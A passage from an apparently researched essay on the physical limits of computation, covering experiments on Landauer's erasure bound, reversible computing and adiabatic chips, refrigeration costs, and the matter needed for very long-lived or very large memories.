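To test the bound on something closer to a computer's memory than a particle in water, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, used flat magnets less than 100 nanometres across. These point "up" or "down", like the bits on a magnetic disk. A field across each magnet removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field then turned the magnet to "up". The experimenters used reflected laser light to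 measure how strongly the magnets responded as the fields changed, then calculated the energy lost. They found 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature, about twice the bound. They describe this as within two standard deviations of the prediction, but by their own figures the gap is slightly larger. They attribute most of the excess to magnets that were misaligned by about a degree.

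This is good evidence that a practical kind of memory can come close to the bound, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Under the formula, the heat should rise in proportion to the temperature. Further runs between 300 and 400 kelvin gave an average of 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the variation from run to run hid any such trend. The laser spot covered about ten thousand magnets, so the result is an average over many bits. A full cycle of the fields took 20 minutes, and the figures exclude the energy used by the electromagnet. The experimenters did not randomise the magnets beforehand, arguing that the first field removes any dependence on the starting direction.

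*Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) also tested a quantum version of the principle, using a single trapped ion, and found that it holds once the formula includes quantum information. The paper adds that erasing a quantum computer's bits may release more heat than erasing ordinary bits, because of correlations between the computer and its surroundings.

Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, studied two parallel clouds of rubidium atoms, 49 micrometres long and 49 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Atoms could at first tunnel from one cloud to the other. The experimenters raised a barrier between the clouds within 2 milliseconds, followed what happened for up to 65 milliseconds, and reconstructed the quantum state from the patterns that the clouds made when they overlapped.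 They then treated one stretch of the clouds' length as the "system" and the rest as its "environment", and checked the equation

$$\frac{\Delta E}{kT} + \Delta S = \Delta I + \Delta D$$

$\Delta E$ is the energy that the environment gains, and $T$ is its effective temperature. $\Delta S$ is the change in the system's entropy (in units of $k$), $\Delta I$ is the change in the correlations between the system and the environment, and $\Delta D$ is the change in how far the environment is from thermal equilibrium. The results agreed with the theory, but the experiment did not erase a bit, and the energy term was small. The equation also holds automatically for any isolated quantum system, so the experiment mainly confirmed that the clouds were well isolated and that the reconstruction worked. The experiment extends Landauer's accounting to complicated quantum systems but does not test the figure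 of $kT \ln 2$.

### Erasing quickly

Reaching the bound takes unlimited time. The drag on a particle is proportional to its speed, so moving it the same distance in half the time doubles both the drag and the heat from friction. The heat above the bound is therefore inversely proportional to the duration. Bérut and colleagues' measurements fit an excess of 8.15 $kT$ divided by the duration in seconds, or about 0.8 $kT$ for a ten-second erasure.

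How much of this excess is unavoidable? Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work $W_{\min}$ needed to erase a bit in a time $\tau$, for someone who can control the forces on the particle at every point:

$$\ln 2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2D\tau} \;\le\; \frac{W_{\min}}{kT} \;\le\; \ln 2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{D\tau}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, which depends mainly on the distance between the wells, and $D$ is the rate at which the particle diffuses. The upper limit applies to slow erasures, which carry the particle to the bottom of the other well. A very fast erasure loses less energy if it pushes the particle only just past the middle and lets it settle afterwards. Halving the distance also halves the speed, so the loss from friction drops to a quarter, which gives the lower limit.

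The excess was about three times the optimum in Jun and colleagues' experiment and almost six times in Bérut and colleagues'. Real equipment can't quite reach the optimum, because that would require forces that change in sudden jumps.

For the particle that Jun and colleagues used, $\sigma^2/D$ is about 3.7 seconds, so even an ideal erasure needs roughly 18 minutes to come within 1% of the bound. This time scales with the square of the distance between the wells. If the wells were a thousand times closer together and the particle diffused at the same rate, erasure could reach the same efficiency a million times faster.

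An agent can also use more hardware instead of more energy. Repairing the archive takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> erasures per second. If each erasure takes 18 minutes, 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices erasing in parallel can keep up, which is fewer than one device per billion stored bits. With half as many devices, each would have to work twice as fast, and the excess energy per bit would double.

Another option is to reduce friction. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam, which loses much less energy to friction than a bead in water. The work needed to erase the bit in a tenth of a second matched the bound to within a measurement uncertainty of 1%. But a beam with little friction exchanges little heat with its surroundings, so it warms up during a fast erasure, and pushing against a warmer beam takes more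 work.

Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon (2023) found in *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* that this warming has a limit. If no heat escapes, the beam's range of possible motions can't shrink. When two wells merge into one, the motions of both must fit into a single well, which doubles the temperature. The average energy of a vibrating beam in a well is $kT$, so doubling it takes $kT$ of work, only 44% more than the Landauer bound. The beam passes this energy to its surroundings afterwards. Some friction remained in the experiment, but even very fast erasures took at most about twice the bound.

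Erasure may also have an absolute speed limit. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) analyses a bit that consists of the presence or absence of one quantum particle, such as an electron. The result suggests that the shortest time for erasure is around $\hbar/kT$, which is 25 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at 300 kelvin and 2.8 picoseconds at 2.7 kelvin. If so, a colder environment lowers the minimum energy and lengthens the minimum time by the same factor.

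### The dispute over foundations

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but Jun and colleagues acknowledge that some physicists and philosophers have remained sceptical. The dispute goes back to James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about a tiny being, or demon, that watches the molecules of a gas. By opening a trapdoor at the right moments, the demon collects the fast molecules on one side and the slow ones on the other, creating a temperature difference that can drive an engine. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy does not fall on average and so rules out turning the heat of a single bath into work with no other effect. Charles Bennett answered that the demon must record what it sees and, to continue indefinitely, must erase its records, which takes at least as much work as it has gained.

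The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton objected in 1998 that this reasoning is either circular or incomplete. If the second law applies to the demon, we already know the demon must fail, and the energy that erasure requires is only a consequence of the law. If the law may not apply, somebody has to show that erasure requires energy without relying on it. They also suggested that a demon could avoid erasure by running one of two programs, depending on where the molecule was. Bennett replied that the two programs must eventually return to the same starting point, which loses the same bit. He conceded that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still useful for explaining why demons fail. The principle can still be used to estimate the energy a goal requires, because a minimum that follows from the second law is as secure as the law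 itself.

Norton later objected to the derivation itself. A particle behind a partition is confined to one chamber, so he denies that a memory full of random data has the entropy of a gas that fills the whole box. He argues that the entropy in the piston procedure arises when someone removes the partition and the particle expands without doing work, and that nobody has shown that every possible erasure includes such a step.

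James Ladyman and colleagues replied in *The connection between logical and thermodynamic irreversibility* (2007) with a proof that doesn't depend on any particular erasure procedure. If a machine could erase a random bit for less than $kT \ln 2$, somebody could record which side of a box a particle is on, let the particle push a piston to gain $kT \ln 2$ of work, and then use the machine to erase the record. The cycle would yield net work from a single heat bath, which would violate the second law.

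Norton answered in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that proofs like this assume too many ideal processes. Some of these could be combined into a device that breaks the second law, so the assumptions contradict one another. The ideal processes also ignore thermal fluctuations. A piston light enough to respond to one particle would jitter, and driving such a step to completion creates extra entropy. For odds of 20 to 1 that the machinery is at the end of a step rather than the start, the amount is $k \ln 20$, or about $3k$, over four times Landauer's figure.

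The experiments can't settle this dispute, because their heat calculations rely on the same statistical physics and leave out the equipment that suppresses the fluctuations. If the fluctuation argument is correct, erasure requires more energy, though perhaps not much more per bit, because one large mechanism could erase many bits at once and spread the extra entropy over all of them. Nobody in the dispute has described a working way to erase random bits into a heat bath using less than $kT \ln 2$ of energy per bit, so the figure remains a reasonable minimum.

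### Erasing with spins instead of heat

A bit can be erased without releasing heat, but doing so uses up something else. Vaccaro and Barnett consider a bit stored in the spin of a particle, a quantum form of angular momentum that can point up (1) or down (0). Without a magnetic field, both directions have the same energy. They replace the heat bath with a large reservoir of other spins, most of which point down.

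When the memory spin exchanges angular momentum with the reservoir, it too will probably end up pointing down. To make this nearly certain, the procedure links the memory to additional spins that all start in the down position. After the first link, states 0 and 1 differ by two units of angular momentum instead of one, after the next link by three, and so on. After each link the spins settle into balance with the reservoir again, and the odds of finding the memory in state 1 fall by a constant factor. The total cost in angular momentum, including the memory's own initial spin, is

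$$\Delta J = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \hbar\, \frac{e^{-n\gamma\hbar}}{1 + e^{-n\gamma\hbar}} > \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\hbar} \ln \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the reservoir's spins that point up. The quantity $1/\gamma$ plays the part that $kT$ plays for heat. If one spin in ten points up, erasing a bit costs about 0.61 $\hbar$ of angular momentum and, in the ideal case, no energy.

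Other conserved quantities could also serve. *Beyond Landauer erasure* (2013) concludes that the quantity needed for erasure is whichever one distinguishes the 0 from the 1. *Discrete fluctuations in memory erasure without energy cost* (Croucher, Bedkihal and Vaccaro, 2016) notes that an erasure can also use a combination of energy and spin.

In practice, stray magnetic fields give the two spin directions slightly different energies, so erasure does take some energy. Vaccaro and Barnett say this energy can be far below $kT \ln 2$ if the erasure finishes before the spins exchange heat with their surroundings, though they admit that large reservoirs would be difficult to build.

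The necessity claim is therefore too narrow about free energy, if free energy means only the ability to do mechanical work. But the reservoir is useful only because its spins are ordered. If half of them pointed up, $\gamma$ would be zero and erasure would require infinite angular momentum. Each erasure makes the reservoir more disordered, and Vaccaro and Barnett accept that total entropy rises. Erasure always uses up negentropy, which an agent can hold as free energy or as ordered spins.

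A reservoir spin with a 10% chance of pointing up has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it can absorb at most 0.53 bits more before it is completely random. Erasing 10<sup>24</sup> bits would use up at least 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> such spins, as many as there are nuclei in about 3 grams of hydrogen. The agent would then need either new ordered spins or a way to reorder the old ones. Reordering them with an ordinary heat bath releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat per bit of entropy removed.

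## What reversible computing saves and what it cannot

The Landauer bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that never deleted data would avoid wasting energy (Quanta Magazine, 2025) and might need almost none. This is a serious objection to the free-energy half of the necessity claim. If the objection is right, an agent could keep computing digits of pi with a fixed supply of free energy and would run short only of memory.

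A computer can avoid erasing anything by keeping everything, but Landauer thought in 1961 that this merely postponed the problem, because the memory eventually fills up and somebody has to clear it. If each of 10<sup>24</sup> bit operations, roughly the scale of the record pi computation, left one unwanted bit behind, those bits would fill that server's forty drives about sixty million times.

Landauer's IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) that a general-purpose computer can be logically reversible at every step and still clear away its intermediate results. He concluded that a computer could plausibly perform useful computations at a useful speed while dissipating considerably less than $kT$ per step.

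### An AND gate that can run backwards

The *Toffoli gate*, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli devised, computes AND without losing information, because it keeps the inputs. It takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. When the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two:

| First bit | Second bit | Third bit before | Third bit after |
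|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Using the gate again flips the third bit back in the last row and leaves the other rows unchanged, so the gate undoes itself. If the third bit starts as 1 instead, it ends as 0 only when both inputs are 1. This operation, NAND, is enough by itself to build any logic circuit, so reversible machines can compute everything that ordinary ones can.

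In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, describes a scheme for converting ordinary chip designs into reversible ones. The scheme replaces each AND gate with a Toffoli gate, and he states that there is no fundamental lower limit on the energy a Toffoli gate dissipates. But each replacement needs a fresh bit set to 0, and the two inputs remain afterwards.

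### Compute, copy, undo

Suppose a machine should output 1 only if three switches, x, y and z, are all on. An ordinary circuit does this with two AND gates. A reversible one needs two working bits, u and v, and an output bit r, all of which start as 0. If all three switches are on, the bits change as follows:

| Step | x y z | u v | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 |
| Toffoli gate on x and y flips u | 1 1 1 | 1 0 | 0 |
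| Toffoli gate on u and z flips v | 1 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 |
| Copy v into r | 1 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the gate on u and z | 1 1 1 | 1 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the gate on x and y | 1 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 |

Running the calculation backwards returns the working bits to blank, ready for the next calculation, without erasing anything. The machine must copy the answer first, because running backwards undoes the answer too.

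The same method works for any program. Bennett's machine runs the program and keeps a record of each step. It then prints the answer and runs the program's steps backward, which disposes of the record. It ends with only the input and the answer.

The leftover input can be a problem. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, an ordinary circuit that overwrites its inputs loses about 1.2 bits at the first AND and 1.3 at the second, releasing at least 7 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at 300 kelvin. The reversible circuit avoids this heat only while it keeps x, y and z. Clearing them later releases at least as much. This hardly matters for computing pi, because the input is just a program and the number of digits wanted.

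### Less memory for more time

In Bennett's account, an ordinary computation of $T$ steps becomes a reversible one of $2T$ steps, with extra memory proportional to $T$ because longer computations produce longer records. He compares this to crossing a river by laying down stepping stones and removing them afterwards, where each stone represents a saved copy of the machine's state. To lay or lift a stone, the walker must be standing on the one before it (or on the bank, for the first stone).

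In 1989 Bennett published a scheme that needs far fewer stones. To leave a stone at the fourth position, and no others, the simple method lays four stones and lifts three, which takes seven moves. A walker with only three stones can still do it in nine:

1. Lay stones 1 and 2, then lift stone 1.
2. Lay stones 3 and 4, then lift stone 3.
3. Lay stone 1 again, lift stone 2, then lift stone 1.

The scheme can treat this entire crossing as a single move in a longer one, and so on. If each level of the scheme has $k$ moves and there are $n$ levels, the machine gets through $k^n$ stages of the original computation by running or undoing $(2k-1)^n$ stages, and never needs more than $n(k-1)+1$ saved copies. For a computation of about a million stages (2<sup>20</sup>), this gives a wide choice:

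| Arrangement | Stages run or undone | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| One level of 1,048,576 | 2.1 million | 1,048,576 |
| Four levels of 32 | 15.8 million | 125 |
| Twenty levels of 2 | 3.5 billion | 21 |

The method in the middle row needs about eight times the work of the simple method and less than an eight-thousandth of the memory. But the extra work takes energy if the machine has any friction. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* warns that a logically reversible computer may still give off heat. If each operation dissipates 0.01 $kT$, an agent that needs more than 69 additional operations to clear a bit by running backwards would use less energy by erasing it.

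### Blank memory, kept results and errors

A reversible computer must start with blank memory. If the memory is random, blanking it takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy per bit, but this needs to be done only once because the computer returns its working memory blank. At room temperature, blanking all the drives of the server that set the pi record would take at least 49 millionths of a joule, which happens to be the energy the server used for each digit.

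Results that the agent keeps also use up blank memory. Even a frictionless machine would need more memory to store more digits of pi, so the scaling claim still holds for matter. An agent that no longer wanted the digits could recover the blank memory by computing them again, cancelling each digit against the stored one, and running the second computation backwards. It couldn't do this with a record of truly random events, such as the arrival times of photons at a telescope, because no program can produce the same record again. A complete history of the world outside the computer would therefore use up negentropy permanently.

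Errors are random in the same way, so running the program backwards does not remove them and can even spread them. If u flips from 1 to 0 by accident just after the machine copies the answer in the example above, the next gate no longer resets v, and the last gate turns u back into 1. Both working bits are then 1 when they should be 0. Without a record of the error, the machine has to erase two bits because of one flip, and in a longer computation it could have to erase many more. So it is best to correct errors soon after they happen.

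If $r$ errors occur per second and the machine has to erase $b$ bits to correct each of them, error correction needs a power of at least

$$P = r\,b\,kT \ln 2$$

With $b = 1$, this is the number of errors per second times the Landauer bound. That is somewhat optimistic, because locating a rare error takes many bits, as it does in the archive. Suppose a simulated mind needs 10<sup>19</sup> bit operations per second, at the high end of the conversion from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second. If one operation in 10<sup>15</sup> goes wrong, there are 10,000 errors per second, each taking about 50 bits to locate, and the minimum power at 300 kelvin is 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> watts. If one operation in a thousand goes wrong, each error takes only about 11 bits to locate, but there are 10<sup>16</sup> errors per second, so the minimum is 0.3 milliwatts. A machine that erased one random bit in every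 operation would need at least 29 milliwatts.

According to Bennett and colleagues, each bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the outside world. Larger, heavier and colder components make fewer errors.

Reversible computing therefore helps much more with some goals than with others. It can avoid nearly all the erasures in computing pi, because the intermediate results all follow from a short program. For the billion-year archive, it can't reduce the information that repairs must discard, because that information describes random failures.

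### Slower operations and more hardware

Bennett and colleagues base their point about friction on *Brownian computers*, in which random thermal motion pushes the parts back and forth along the path of the computation and a weak force makes forward steps slightly more likely. The enzyme that copies DNA into messenger RNA is a natural Brownian computer, and Bennett used this copying as a physical example of reversible computation in 1973.

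If a force supplies 0.1 $kT$ per forward step, such a machine takes about 20 random steps, forward and backward, to advance by one. With 0.01 $kT$ it takes about 200, so the computation is ten times slower but dissipates a tenth as much energy per step of progress. The dissipation and the speed both approach zero as the force does.

In electronics, the friction comes from electrical resistance. Suppose that a wire with capacitance $C$ has to go from zero to a voltage $V$. Connecting it directly to a fixed supply turns $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$ into heat, however small the resistance. But if the supply voltage rises steadily over a time $\tau$, a constant current of $CV/\tau$ flows through the resistance $R$, and the heat is

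$$E = \left(\frac{CV}{\tau}\right)^2 R\,\tau = \frac{RC}{\tau}\,CV^2$$

This holds when $\tau$ is much longer than $RC$, the wire's response time. A ramp ten times as long then produces a tenth of the heat.

As with slow erasures, the agent then needs more devices to keep up the same output. Here are three ways to perform 10<sup>18</sup> bit operations per second at 300 kelvin, with made-up but consistent values for the friction:

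| Operations per second per device | Friction per operation | Devices | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>9</sup> | 10 $kT$ | 10<sup>9</sup> | 41 milliwatts |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 1 $kT$ | 10<sup>10</sup> | 4.1 milliwatts |
| 10<sup>7</sup> | 0.1 $kT$ | 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.41 milliwatts |

The number of devices multiplied by the power is the same in every row, so an agent can reduce the energy or the matter its machine uses only by increasing the other by the same factor.

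Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, describes this trade in an article by FirstPrinciples. She says that halving the clock speed reduces the energy by a factor of four. She must mean power, since each operation takes half the energy and there are half as many operations per second. Two such chips can then do the same work as the original with half the electricity, but this requires buying a second chip.

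When each operation in a long chain depends on the one before it, adding devices can't make up for slower steps. A deadline for finishing the chain therefore sets a minimum for the friction, and a simulated mind that must react at human speed always has such a deadline.

### The best speed

Even an agent with endless time and hardware should not run its gates as slowly as possible. Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors happen at a constant rate, a slower operation leaves more time for something to go wrong. The total cost of an operation that takes a time $\tau$ is then

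$$E(\tau) = \frac{a}{\tau} + b\tau$$

where $a$ describes the friction and $b$ is the average cost of correcting the errors that one gate suffers per second. The total is lowest when both terms are equal, which happens at $\tau = \sqrt{a/b}$, and the minimum is $2\sqrt{ab}$.

For the devices in the table, $a$ is 10<sup>−8</sup> $kT$ seconds. If each gate suffers one error every four days and correcting it dissipates 35 $kT$, enough to erase 50 bits, then $b$ is about 10<sup>−4</sup> $kT$ per second and the best duration is a hundredth of a second. At that speed, friction and errors each dissipate a millionth of $kT$ per operation. Performing 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second then takes only 8 billionths of a watt, but it requires 10<sup>16</sup> gates, ten million times as many as in the table's first row. Running ten times slower would require ten times the gates and about five times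 the power.

Bennett and colleagues note that this speed is best only if stored negentropy is the scarce resource and computer hardware is not. Building hardware also takes energy. If each gate takes a million $kT$ to make and lasts ten years, its construction adds about 0.003 $kT$ per second, some thirty times the energy lost to errors. The best duration then falls from 10 milliseconds to less than 2.

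The objection is right that nobody can name a minimum energy per operation that holds for all possible machines. But for any particular machine with friction and errors, the minimum $2\sqrt{ab}$ is above zero, and better engineering can reduce it but not remove it. Toffoli and Edward Fredkin described an idealised computer without friction, in which billiard balls collide without losing energy and compute at full speed. However, every collision magnifies any slight deviation in a ball's path, so the balls soon go astray unless something corrects them, and the corrections erase information. The free-energy half of the necessity claim therefore holds for every realistic machine, although the amount of energy can be extremely small.

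### Test chips

Building such machines has proved difficult. In DeBenedictis's account, the US government advisory group JASON recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen programmes have since used ordinary transistors to make *adiabatic* test chips, which charge and discharge gradually. Many of these chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. He describes an "infinite loop" in which researchers persuade funders that they can manage the known problems, then reach the same milestone as the previous project. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories are more optimistic, describing many of the apparent barriers as demolished but noting that difficult challenges remain.

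Adiabatic circuits need both a special power supply and reversible logic. The supply is usually a *resonator*, in which energy moves back and forth between the chip's wires and an inductor (typically a coil). It can discharge a wire gradually only if it starts at the wire's present voltage, so the circuit must still have information elsewhere about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Without that information, the circuit has to discharge the wire abruptly and waste the energy.

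DeBenedictis blames the repeated failures on the inductor. He calculates that ordinary copper inductors built into a 100-watt chip would limit the gain in energy efficiency to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if nothing else in the system lost any energy. A common rule of thumb is that customers switch to a new technology only for a tenfold gain.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, shows how published figures can shrink between simulation and measurement. The company at first expected to recycle 50% of the energy. Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, published before the chip arrived, attributes this figure to simulations of the resonator. The chip's logic had only simple shift registers and adders, because Vaire had put most of its effort into the resonator. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that initial tests of the components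 suggested a similar halving of electricity use, but that nobody had independently verified the results.

The measured saving was smaller. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used around 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip performing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in EE Times, gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, both at 500 megahertz. It dates the announcement to March 2025, months before the August test, which makes it a less reliable source. If these factors are the energy used by a conventional circuit divided by that used by the new one, they correspond to savings of 44% and 29%, and the adder's figure agrees with Science News.

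The saving is a third smaller for an adder, which computes something, than for an array of capacitors, which only stores and returns charge. A whole computer also has memory, long connections and control circuits. If adders and similar logic used a fifth of its energy, a 29% saving there would reduce the total by less than 6%.

Ordinary software is another obstacle because it constantly overwrites data. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, chief executive Rodolfo Rosini says Vaire's chip will look conventional from the outside so that existing software can run on it. That makes the chip easier to sell, but the overwritten data will still have to be erased somewhere unless the hardware keeps it.

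Michael Frank, who is Vaire's senior scientist and so not a neutral judge, says that Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with such a power supply on board. DeBenedictis, who works elsewhere, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anybody before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He noted that adiabatic chips are slow, and that packing more of them together to compensate raises the cost. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described Vaire's component as promising but said that further demonstrators must follow.

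### The refrigerator on the bill

Superconductors are attractive for low-energy computing because they carry current without resistance. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that stores information in a single whirlpool of current. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy that physics allows. However, it works at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), and Amir notes that refrigeration considerably reduces its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

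If the minimum is the Landauer bound at 4 kelvin, the bit uses about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> joules per flip. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. With refrigeration included, a flip takes at least 1.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, five times the bound at room temperature. Cooling therefore brings the bit no closer to the bound, although a material that works only in the cold may still be far more efficient than an ordinary transistor.

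DeBenedictis proposes making only the inductors from superconductors and keeping ordinary transistors for the logic. In his simulation, the circuit recycles 29/30 of the energy from one clock cycle to the next. The remaining thirtieth must be removed as heat at 4 kelvin, and even with an ideal refrigerator this would bring the total energy use to 2.5 times that of an ordinary chip at room temperature. He expects cold transistors to work at 0.4 volts instead of 1, which would reduce the circuit's energy use to 16% of its previous level and the total, including refrigeration, to about 40% of the ordinary chip's. A refrigerator that needed more than 2.5 times the ideal amount of work would eliminate this saving.

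The energy balance is better for a chip that has to be cold anyway, which is why DeBenedictis's main example is a controller for quantum computers. It is also better at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where some superconductors still work. With the same recycling and an ideal refrigerator, total energy use at that temperature would be about 13% of the original, even without the lower voltage. But the inductors take up space. He estimates that one or two superconducting layers can store enough energy for the quantum controller, while a high-end AI chip would need hundreds.

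## How much matter the hardware needs

Reversible computing saves energy partly by using more gates and running them more slowly, so an agent that tries to use less energy may need more matter. The minimum amount of matter depends on how many bits the goal requires, how fast they must change, and how far signals must travel between them.

### Why a bit needs a barrier and some mass

A stored bit must keep its value until the machine changes it. Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, analyse a simple case, an electron that sits in one of two wells with an energy barrier between them. The electron can escape in the same two ways as the archive's bits. For a barrier of height $E_b$ and width $r$ and a particle of mass $m$, the probability is roughly $e^{-E_b/kT}$ for heat and $e^{-2r\sqrt{2mE_b}/\hbar}$ for tunnelling. Once the electron is as likely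 to have changed wells as not, its position reveals nothing about what the machine stored. Setting each probability to one half and adding the two resulting heights gives an approximate minimum:

$$E_b^{\min} \approx kT \ln 2 + \frac{\hbar^2 (\ln 2)^2}{8mr^2}$$

At 300 kelvin, the two terms are equal for an electron behind a barrier half a nanometre wide.

Useful memory needs a much higher barrier. If heat jostles a bit a trillion times a second, a barrier of 40 $kT$ holds it for about three days on average, and one of 60 $kT$ for 3.6 million years. The billion-year archive of 10<sup>24</sup> bits needs about 121 $kT$. A high barrier does not mean that erasing the bit uses a lot of energy, because the machine can lower the barrier first and recover the energy, as in Jun and colleagues' experiment.

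The bit needs mass because light particles tunnel easily. At room temperature, the archive's barrier must be at least 6.7 nanometres wide for an electron to tunnel through it no more often than it escapes by heat. For a carbon atom, 0.045 nanometres is enough, less than a third of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. The electron figure agrees with *Fundamental limits for logic and memory*, a textbook chapter on electron switches, which finds that tunnelling quickly ruins them at around 5 nanometres. So the densest long-lived memory would store its bits in atoms.

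Cooling makes heat less likely to push an electron over a barrier, but it doesn't reduce tunneling. At 3 kelvin, a barrier of 121 $kT$ is a hundred times lower than at 300 kelvin. An electron tunnels through a lower barrier more easily, so the barrier would have to be ten times as wide to prevent tunneling equally well.

### What the archive would weigh

At one bit per atom, storing 10<sup>24</sup> bits takes 20 grams of carbon. A diamond could hold them if each atom were either carbon-12 or the heavier carbon-13. Nobody knows how to write or read such a diamond atom by atom, but Lloyd sees no physical reason why one atom couldn't store one bit, and some quantum computers already store information on single atoms and nuclei.

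Today's solid-state storage is much heavier. The forty drives in the server that set the pi record together hold 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, so the archive would fill about 2.4 billion such drives. The mass in the table is based on an assumed 200 grams per drive. DNA can hold two bits per base pair because it has four possible letters, and each base pair weighs about as much as 54 carbon atoms.

| Medium | One copy | Eleven copies |
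|---|---|---|
| One bit per carbon atom | 20 grams | 220 grams |
| Double-stranded DNA | 540 grams | 5.9 kilograms |
| Solid-state drives | 470,000 tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes |

The DNA figure is a minimum, since real DNA storage also needs addresses, error correction and several copies of each molecule.

Repairs need little extra matter if the agent reuses its atoms. At one failure per million bits per year, each bit fails about a thousand times in a billion years. Throwing away an atom at every failure would use up 220 kilograms of carbon, but a failed bit usually needs rewriting rather than a new atom.

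The equipment for reading the archive may weigh more than the archive. Comparing all eleven copies once a year requires reading 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second. At a trillion bits per second per channel, the rate in one of Lloyd's examples, this takes 350,000 channels. If each weighed a gram, together they would weigh 1,600 times as much as the diamonds. A single channel would take over 3,000 years to read even 10<sup>23</sup> bits (Lloyd rounds this up to 10,000).

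A single accident could also destroy all eleven copies if they were in one place. Suppose the agent keeps a full set at each of several sites, each site has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed in any million years, and the surviving sites then rebuild the lost ones. With $n$ sites, the chance of losing them all in the same million years is 10<sup>−n</sup>. Nine sites reduce the risk of losing everything over a billion years to about one in a million.

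An archive with a fixed number of sites will eventually be lost, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that adding backups at a logarithmic rate gives a system some chance of surviving indefinitely. In this example, the agent could add two sites whenever the archive's age increases tenfold. The risk of loss in each such period would then be a tenth of the risk in the one before, so the total risk would stay small. Reaching 10<sup>34</sup> years, the earliest that protons are likely to decay, would take fifty more sites and 11 more kilograms of diamond. Even an agent that always wants a safer archive may therefore need very little matter to store it.

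### The memory of a supercluster

An agent that wants to store as much as possible needs much more matter. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the storage capacity of a supercluster of galaxies, assuming a mass of 10<sup>43</sup> kilograms within a radius of 163 million light years. They divide the mass and volume equally among the bits and make the barriers of diamond. The number of bits is at its maximum when each bit's share of diamond is just enough for its barrier.

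Sandberg and colleagues get 10<sup>61</sup> bits at the present background temperature of 3 kelvin, and 10<sup>75</sup> in the extremely cold far future, when only tunnelling matters. But to store 10<sup>75</sup> bits, each bit would have to weigh less than an electron. Neutrinos are light enough, but nobody knows how to confine them so that they store information reliably. Because matter comes in atoms, they put the practical limit at about 10<sup>69</sup> bits.

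The published calculation has two apparent slips. In one, the formula for the minimum barrier, taken from Zhirnov and colleagues, has $\hbar$ where it should have $\hbar^2$, so the second term as printed isn't an energy. This is probably a misprint, because the printed version would limit the supercluster to about 4 × 10<sup>65</sup> bits at any temperature, far below the published 10<sup>75</sup>.

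Sandberg and colleagues also give the total bond energy of diamond as 1.9 kilojoules per mole, but that is its enthalpy of formation, the small difference in energy between diamond and graphite. Breaking all the bonds takes about 700 kilojoules per mole, since each atom has four bonds, each shared with a neighbour. The barriers could therefore be some 370 times stronger than they assume.

Neither slip explains the figure of 10<sup>61</sup>. Their inputs give about 6 × 10<sup>70</sup> bits at 3 kelvin, and the correct bond energy gives 2 × 10<sup>73</sup>. They would get 10<sup>61</sup> if each barrier had about one six-billionth of the energy their inputs imply. The same factor also roughly reproduces the 10<sup>75</sup>, so they may have assumed, without saying so, that barriers make up only a minute fraction of the mass.

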